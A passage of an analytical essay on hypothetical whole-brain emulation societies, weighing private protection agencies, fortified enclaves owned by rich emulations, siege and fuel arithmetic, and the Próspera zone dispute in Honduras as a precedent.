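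Forethought's other remedies are easier to apply to emulations. It recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several independent suppliers and that no one person command enough of them to stage a coup. This would mean drawing each force from many copy families and giving different commanders different families. The law could also cap how many armed copies any one landlord may run. The cap would have to count stored files and spare robot bodies, because a landlord could use them to start more copies later.

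### Whether protection agencies would become a government

A landlord's guards answer to the landlord, which is little comfort to a resident whose quarrel is with the landlord. She might prefer to hire her own protectors. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), used a thought experiment to work out what would happen if everyone did that and there was no government:

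1. People have rights and may defend them, but doing so alone is dangerous and takes up their time, so they pay agencies to do it.
2. Sooner or later, customers of two agencies have a dispute, and the agencies reach opposite verdicts.
3. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the other's customers switch to it. If each wins near its own base, customers move or switch until there is a border between them. If the two are evenly matched, they tire of the expense and agree to obey a common court.
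4. Whichever of these happens, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system of judgment and enforcement.
5. The dominant agency stops outsiders from punishing its customers by methods it considers unreliable. Since this leaves the outsiders less able to defend themselves, it owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to pay is to protect them as well.

The last step produces what Nozick called a minimal state, although nobody set out to create one. His argument depends on the fact that protection, unlike most goods, is less valuable when other sellers are stronger. The second-best agency may be useless to its customers in a dispute with the best.

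The economist David Friedman, who favours a market in protection, expected agencies to avoid most fights by agreeing on arbitrators beforehand. He thought two or three agencies might well combine, but that if there were thousands, customers would leave any group of them that began to behave like a government.

Emulation seems to strengthen Nozick's argument. An agency of biological humans has trouble growing because good officers are scarce, whereas an emulated agency could copy its best officer as many times as it had machines to run the copies. Emulated customers would also switch agencies faster. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has 2.7 subjective years in each calendar day to compare two agencies' records and switch. A small advantage could therefore turn into dominance before biological humans in the area knew that either agency existed.

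Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reaches a different view by asking what makes emulations vulnerable. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation whose landlord controls her computer meets all these conditions. She would be less vulnerable if she had more independent suppliers, if she needed what they supplied less, or if they had less freedom to refuse.

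In Chomanski's thought experiment, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child, who would otherwise never live. If he accepts, the genie will implant a device in the child that lets Balthasar alter the child's mind or kill the child at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible to accept in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar from abusing the device. An inspector would not be a sure safeguard, because inspectors are also self-interested and often ignorant.

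Chomanski therefore doubts that a central authority would do well. A licensing board for the makers of emulations could fall under the influence of whoever profits from the licences. He cites studies of compulsory reporting of suspected child abuse and of investigations by child protection services that found no effect on children's wellbeing. He also says there is little solid evidence that medical research ethics boards protect research subjects. He raises the same objection to Sandberg's proposal that emulations should own their hardware or have legal protection for it, since ordinary officials would have to enforce the rule. Letting citizens challenge the officials might help, but he doubts that voters would make the effort for emulations.

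He would let emulations buy protection from competing agencies. Each agency would profit by treating its customers well and by looking for emulations that its rivals neglected, since they might switch. It might also search electricity records for secret laboratories. He also suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

Emulations near subsistence could barely afford this. Residents who earn $4.10 an hour and pay $4 of it for their machines have ten cents left. If a million of them each gave an agency five cents an hour, half of their spare income, it would have $50,000 an hour. That would pay for about 2,300 emulated guards in bodies that cost $22 an hour, or one guard for every 440 residents, which is close to the ratio of police officers to people in England. A copy who exists for five hours could offer only 25 cents in total,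 and few agencies would compete for it.

Chomanski's evidence shows that public protectors often fail, but not that private ones would do better, and he only sketches the agencies. The larger problem is that the scheme requires customers to be able to leave. If a landlord won't release an emulation's file, her agency can appeal to a court, which needs a government to enforce its rulings, or send armed men to fetch the file. Agencies that send armed men are in the position Nozick describes, and one of them will probably end up in charge. The emulations would then have the single protector that Chomanski wanted to avoid, and they would not have voted for it.

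His suggestion about citizenship is more plausible because it doesn't need two armed forces in the same place. Each government would keep Weber's monopoly on legitimate force within its own borders, and an emulation who disliked one government could send her file to another. This would work only if every government enforced a right to leave, including against itself, and some other country had spare machines. If the nearest alternative were full or hostile, emulations would still depend on one protector.

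Neither route helps emulations that can't make their own choices. Chomanski concedes that emulated animals could not sign contracts with an agency. A stolen copy on a thief's computer couldn't either. Nozick's dominant agency would owe protection to the outsiders it had disarmed, but they would receive it only if the agency recognised them as people.

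## Fortified enclaves owned by rich emulations

An emulation with enough money could buy the computers she ran on, the building that housed them and the land around it, and hire guards who answered to her. She then wouldn't need a landlord or a protection agency to keep her running. If her relatives and business partners moved in too, she would own a fortified enclave, which is a private settlement with controlled entry, its own guards and some of its own rules.

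### From São Paulo to the server hall

The term "fortified enclaves" comes from the anthropologist Teresa Caldeira, who studied São Paulo. Her *Building Up Walls* (1996) describes three patterns of segregation there over about a century. The city was compact until the 1940s. Later, the rich lived mostly in the centre and the poor on the outskirts. More recently, rich and poor have often lived close together again, separated by walls and guards. Caldeira defines fortified enclaves as "privatized, enclosed, and monitored spaces for residence, consumption, leisure, and work", according to a blogger's reading notes (horizon line, *Teresa Caldeira's "Fortified Enclaves"*, 2005).

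That definition includes shopping centres and office complexes as well as housing. All of these remain under Brazilian law, whereas an emulation that owned an enclave would make some of its laws.

| Settlement | Who makes the rules | Where a resident can appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Gated estate | The state, plus house rules on matters such as parking | Ordinary courts |
| Company town | The state, but one employer owns the homes and often the shops | Ordinary courts, at the risk of losing job and home together |
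| Special economic zone | The state, which grants exemptions from taxes or other laws | Ordinary courts, or special ones that the state allows |
| Fortified enclave | The owner, in part, with the host state's permission | The owner's own judges, then the host state's courts if they can enforce a ruling |
| Sovereign state | Its own government | Its own courts, with nobody above them |

A real place can fit more than one row of the table. An enclave full of emulated workers would also be a company town, and a harsh one if the owner could both fire the workers and pause them.

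### Who could afford one

Most of Hanson's emulations earn barely enough to pay for their machines. The easiest way to become a rich emulation is therefore to be rich before the scan and keep the money, which requires the law to treat the emulation and the original human as the same person. An emulation could also make a fortune after the scan.

An emulation could get rich by starting early. While contract lawyers still earn $100 an hour and the machines to run an emulation cost $4 per hour of its work, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could save $96,000 per calendar hour. If that sum doubled every month, it would be worth about $393 million after a year. Once copying had pushed pay down to $4.10, a newly scanned emulation could save only $100 in the same calendar hour. The early emulation might never receive this money, though, if the firm that paid for her scan had a claim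 on her earnings.

Another way is to limit the number of copies. Hanson suggested in Extropy that some copy families would decide centrally how many members to create, to keep their prices up. If one family worked 25 per cent faster than anyone else in a trade that pays $4.10 an hour, clients would pay its members up to about $5.12. If every member could copy herself freely, the copies would underbid each other until pay was back near $4. By limiting its numbers centrally, the family could charge just under $5.12 and no outsider could undercut it. A million copies would then earn over $1 million an hour more than their machines cost. Whoever controlled the family's decisions could keep most of this, so an emulation might become rich from the work of a million poor copies of herself.

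She could also buy hardware and rent it to others. About half of the $4 pays for hardware, so she would collect roughly $2 an hour from each tenant before paying for replacements.

Hanson argued that delaying the technology would make this inequality worse. He thought the first few emulations would have a strong advantage if scanning were very expensive compared with copying, or if computers were already cheap enough to run them fast. A delay would make both more likely, because computers would keep improving. If a competitor's scan were ready a month after the first, the first emulation would by then have gained five months of experience at five times human speed, or 83 years at 1,000 times. Hanson thought billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost all the jobs.

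The argument about speed is convincing, but the one about scanning costs is weaker, because delay could make scanning cheaper too. If thousands of scans were already stored when a ban ended, nobody would have much of a head start. Governments could also use the time to spread ownership of computers more widely. Delay would increase inequality most if a few firms kept working in secret while everyone else obeyed the ban.

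### Reasons to live apart

Emulations and biological humans would live partly apart for engineering reasons. Emulations would need dense cities to keep communication delays short, and those cities would be too hot for biological humans. According to Reason, Hanson expects the cities to be near the poles and the sea, where cooling is easier, and guesses that the first might be in Norway. Heat and communication delays explain why emulations would live close to each other, but not why rich ones would shut out poor ones.

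Fear of theft could lead rich emulations to live in fortified enclaves. Hanson warned in Extropy that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illegal copies, tortured into working as slaves in hidden places. He imagined emulations who preferred bodies with skulls that destroyed themselves if anyone broke in, and who were wary of travelling as data without strong encryption. A rich emulation would have particular reason to worry, because the skill that made her family rich would also make her file worth stealing. A thief who sold her work cheaply would drive down the prices her family could charge.

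An enclave would make theft harder by restricting what leaves. If the owner limited all outgoing traffic to one gigabit per second, a 170-terabyte file would take almost 16 days to send, and somebody would probably notice. A thief who already had a close relative's file would need only the 1 per cent that differed, which would take under four hours. The limit would also slow the residents' own backups, so the owner might send tapes out by van, which thieves could rob. A dishonest technician could also carry a tape out of any building, however well fortified.

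An ordinary data centre could offer slow outgoing lines and sealed computers to any paying tenant, without private courts or an army.

### Ten days without power

An enclave could draw 100 megawatts, as a large data centre might. If its host government cut off the electricity for ten days during a dispute, the enclave would need diesel generators, which burn about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. They would use 600,000 litres a day, or 6 million litres in all. The owner would need to have stored that fuel, about 200 tanker loads, beforehand.

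A ten-day siege lasts about 27 subjective years for residents running at 1,000 times human speed, if the owner has enough fuel to keep them running that fast. A minister who takes twelve hours to answer a message keeps them waiting more than sixteen months. The government might see the siege as a mild warning, even though it could take up most of a resident's career. Residents who wanted a compromise might have lost the argument long before the siege ended.

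Data centres usually store fuel for only a day or a few. With two days' worth, the residents could run at full speed for 5.5 subjective years. If power use falls in proportion to speed, they could instead slow to 200 times human speed and make the fuel last the full ten days, still experiencing 5.5 years. At human speed it would last 2,000 days. Pumps and guards would need power at any speed, so the real figure would be lower, but a biological town without food deliveries would have to surrender much sooner.

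The residents could save their mental states and shut down the enclave's computers. They would feel nothing while switched off, but they couldn't stop soldiers from walking in and taking the drives. Slowing down is also risky because they would lose the speed that lets them outthink the people outside.

The owner would also have to decide who gets the fuel. If the richest tenth of the residents kept running at full speed and the rest were turned off, two days' fuel would last about twenty days. The poorer residents would probably find out only when they were turned back on, and might decide that the owner was more dangerous to them than the host government.

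A shortage of spare parts would take longer to matter. Few chips fail in ten days, and a chip that works for five years lasts a fast resident 5,000 subjective years. But if the host blocks imports of new chips and the economy doubles every month, the share of the economy held by an enclave that can't expand would fall to a sixty-fourth of its former level in six months. The enclave might still be safe, but its rivals could afford far more guards.

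Owners could reduce these dangers by building their own power stations and chip factories, but both are large, easy to see, and within some country's territory.

### Crime, trust and politics outside the walls

*Fortified enclaves and urban segregation*, a study of the Brazilian city of Ribeirão Preto, found that people who used fortified enclaves gave fear of violent crime as their main reason for leaving public space. The enclaves were concentrated in the south of the city, which deepened the divide between the south and the poorer north.

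The evidence that gates reduce crime is mixed. Using a national American survey, Lynn Addington and Callie Marie Rennison found less burglary in gated communities than elsewhere (*Keeping the Barbarians Outside the Gate?*, 2015). Gregory Breetzke, Karina Landman and Ellen Cohn found more burglary in and around gated communities in the South African city of Tshwane (*Is it safer behind the gates?*, 2014). Burglars may target wealthier areas, and worried people may build gates where crime is already high, so neither study isolates the effect of the gates themselves. The studies also provide little evidence about protection from an army or a computer intruder.

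Walls seem better at making people feel safe than at reducing crime. Georjeanna Wilson-Doenges (2000) compared gated and open communities in California. Residents of the high-income gated community felt safer than those of a similar open one, although the difference in crime was not significant. The gated residents also had a weaker sense of community. The study compared only a few communities, so the finding is only suggestive.

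Caldeira's main worry is the effect of enclaves on democracy. In a passage that the urban blog Polis (2012) reproduces, she argues that democracy needs people to recognise members of other groups as fellow citizens with similar rights. Enclaves encourage a sense that the groups belong to "separate universes" and have irreconcilable claims. She thinks the architecture has this effect whatever the owners intend and whatever kind of government the country has.

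This interpretation is based on one city, and it may exaggerate the effects of walls. São Paulo's enclaves spread while Brazil was returning to democracy, and the country kept holding elections. But her argument seems stronger for emulations than for rich Brazilians, because nobody in São Paulo doubts that the people behind the walls are conscious. A biological teenager who knows an enclave only by its fence, cameras and hot exhaust air would find it much easier to believe that nobody lives there.

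### Próspera and Honduras

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, shows how a state can come to regret giving a private company power over part of its territory. The zone houses no emulations and has no army. Its developer, Honduras Próspera, planned to make money from property and from the fees residents pay for "governance-as-a-service". The zone has low taxes and its own common-law rules, although Honduras has a quite different legal tradition.

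The permission was contentious from the start. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, says Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow an earlier version of them, based on the economist Paul Romer's idea of "charter cities". Opponents brought more than 50 legal challenges, and the Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. That December, Congress removed four judges who had opposed the scheme. A month later it passed a similar one, under which the state created Próspera.

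The law tried to reassure investors who worried that a later government would repeal the zones' rules. According to Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the company's pleading in its case against the state, the rules would stay in force for at least ten years after any repeal. Honduras then signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed them for 50 years. Another clause of the law gave everyone in the zones the best treatment promised to anyone under a trade agreement, so the company argues that the guarantee to Kuwaitis also covered Americans on Roatán. The company raised over $166 million.

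Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 on a promise to abolish the zones. Congress repealed the zone law in April 2022, nine years after creating the scheme, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declared the framework void from the beginning. Honduras Próspera complains that Castro's government had packed the court. The zones' opponents make a similar complaint about the judges removed in 2012. The company also alleges that officials threatened its staff, and that the zone's first chief executive resigned after an attempt on his life.

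The company dismisses the objection that a state must have a monopoly over governance as a "medieval view of sovereignty". It cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. But people can oppose something without basing their vote on it, so the poll doesn't show that the other 97 per cent were content with the zones. Some neighbours did benefit. The company says that 40 per cent of the nearby village of Crawfish Rock depends on the zone, and that it brought the village running water and English classes.

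Honduras Próspera took its case to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim* (2025) puts the original claim at $10.7 billion, nearly a third of Honduras's annual output. It reports that the investors did not have to try the Honduran courts first. By October 2025 the company was asking for $1.63 billion if Honduras would not restore its rights.

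Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but that did not end the case. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that a new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the country up again on 6 March 2026. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026) dates the return to 16 August. Honduras argues that the trade agreement exempts its essential security interests, and that Próspera was never lawfully set up. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued in March, the tribunal refused to decide such objections separately from the rest of the case.

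Asfura's return to ICSID didn't make the zones legal again, and *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described them as still legally void in September. Próspera has nevertheless kept operating, and in July it agreed a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German firm Merck KGaA, according to *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (La Prensa, 2026).

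In September, Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. Lopez's *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (2026) reports that the state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, considered the appointment contrary to Honduran law and was weighing legal action. After his office filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, Próspera proposed talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Ortega's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para resolver situación de las Zede* (2026) reports that the head of the National Anti-Corruption Council had also called for talks, within the limits of the Supreme Court's ruling.

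Próspera's case is somewhat encouraging for an emulation who wants to buy an enclave. Four years after the repeal, Honduras had not closed the zone by force, and the zone had survived without an army. An army would have given the government a much stronger reason to send in troops. The prospect of paying $1.63 billion may also have restrained the government, though it would deter a richer state less.

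But Próspera's residents could tolerate years of legal uncertainty more easily than fast emulations could. The tribunal noted in March that the case had already run for three years. That is longer than Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last, and an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as 3,000 years. A host government could also switch off an enclave's electricity in an afternoon. Damages awarded years later would be little use to residents whose files had disappeared by then.

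### Safer for one family, riskier for all

An enclave might be a sensible purchase for one family even if widespread enclaves made everyone less safe. As an invented example, suppose each rich family in a mixed city faces a 1 per cent risk per year of theft or attack, and a 0.5 per cent risk of a general conflict with biological humans. A family that builds an enclave cuts the first risk to 0.1 per cent and hardly changes the second, so its total falls from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. If every rich family does the same, and their separation raises the risk of conflict to 2 per cent, each faces a total of 2.1 per cent, which is more than before anyone built an enclave. Their biological neighbours also face the extra danger, without the protection.

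In this example, the walls are worth having for the families if separation adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the risk of conflict. No study of human segregation gives a figure precise enough to tell whether it would. If people rarely attack those they live and trade with, as the argument for integration holds, the increase could be substantial. Poor emulations excluded from the enclaves could also become enemies. Reason lists fighting between rich and poor copy families among the possible conflicts in an emulation society.

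However, much of the protection doesn't require legal separation. A rich family could keep its files on sealed machines in a hot building by the sea and still pay local taxes, use the host's courts and let inspectors in. It could also sell shares in the building to people in the nearest town, to give them a stake in its safety. Private law and a private army add less protection against thieves and are the features most likely to alarm a government.

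Dependence on the host's electricity is harder to judge, because it leaves the residents open to a siege but also reassures the neighbours, who can more easily tolerate a very fast and very rich settlement if they know they could turn it off. An owner's own power station would protect her from a ten-day power cut but remove that reassurance.
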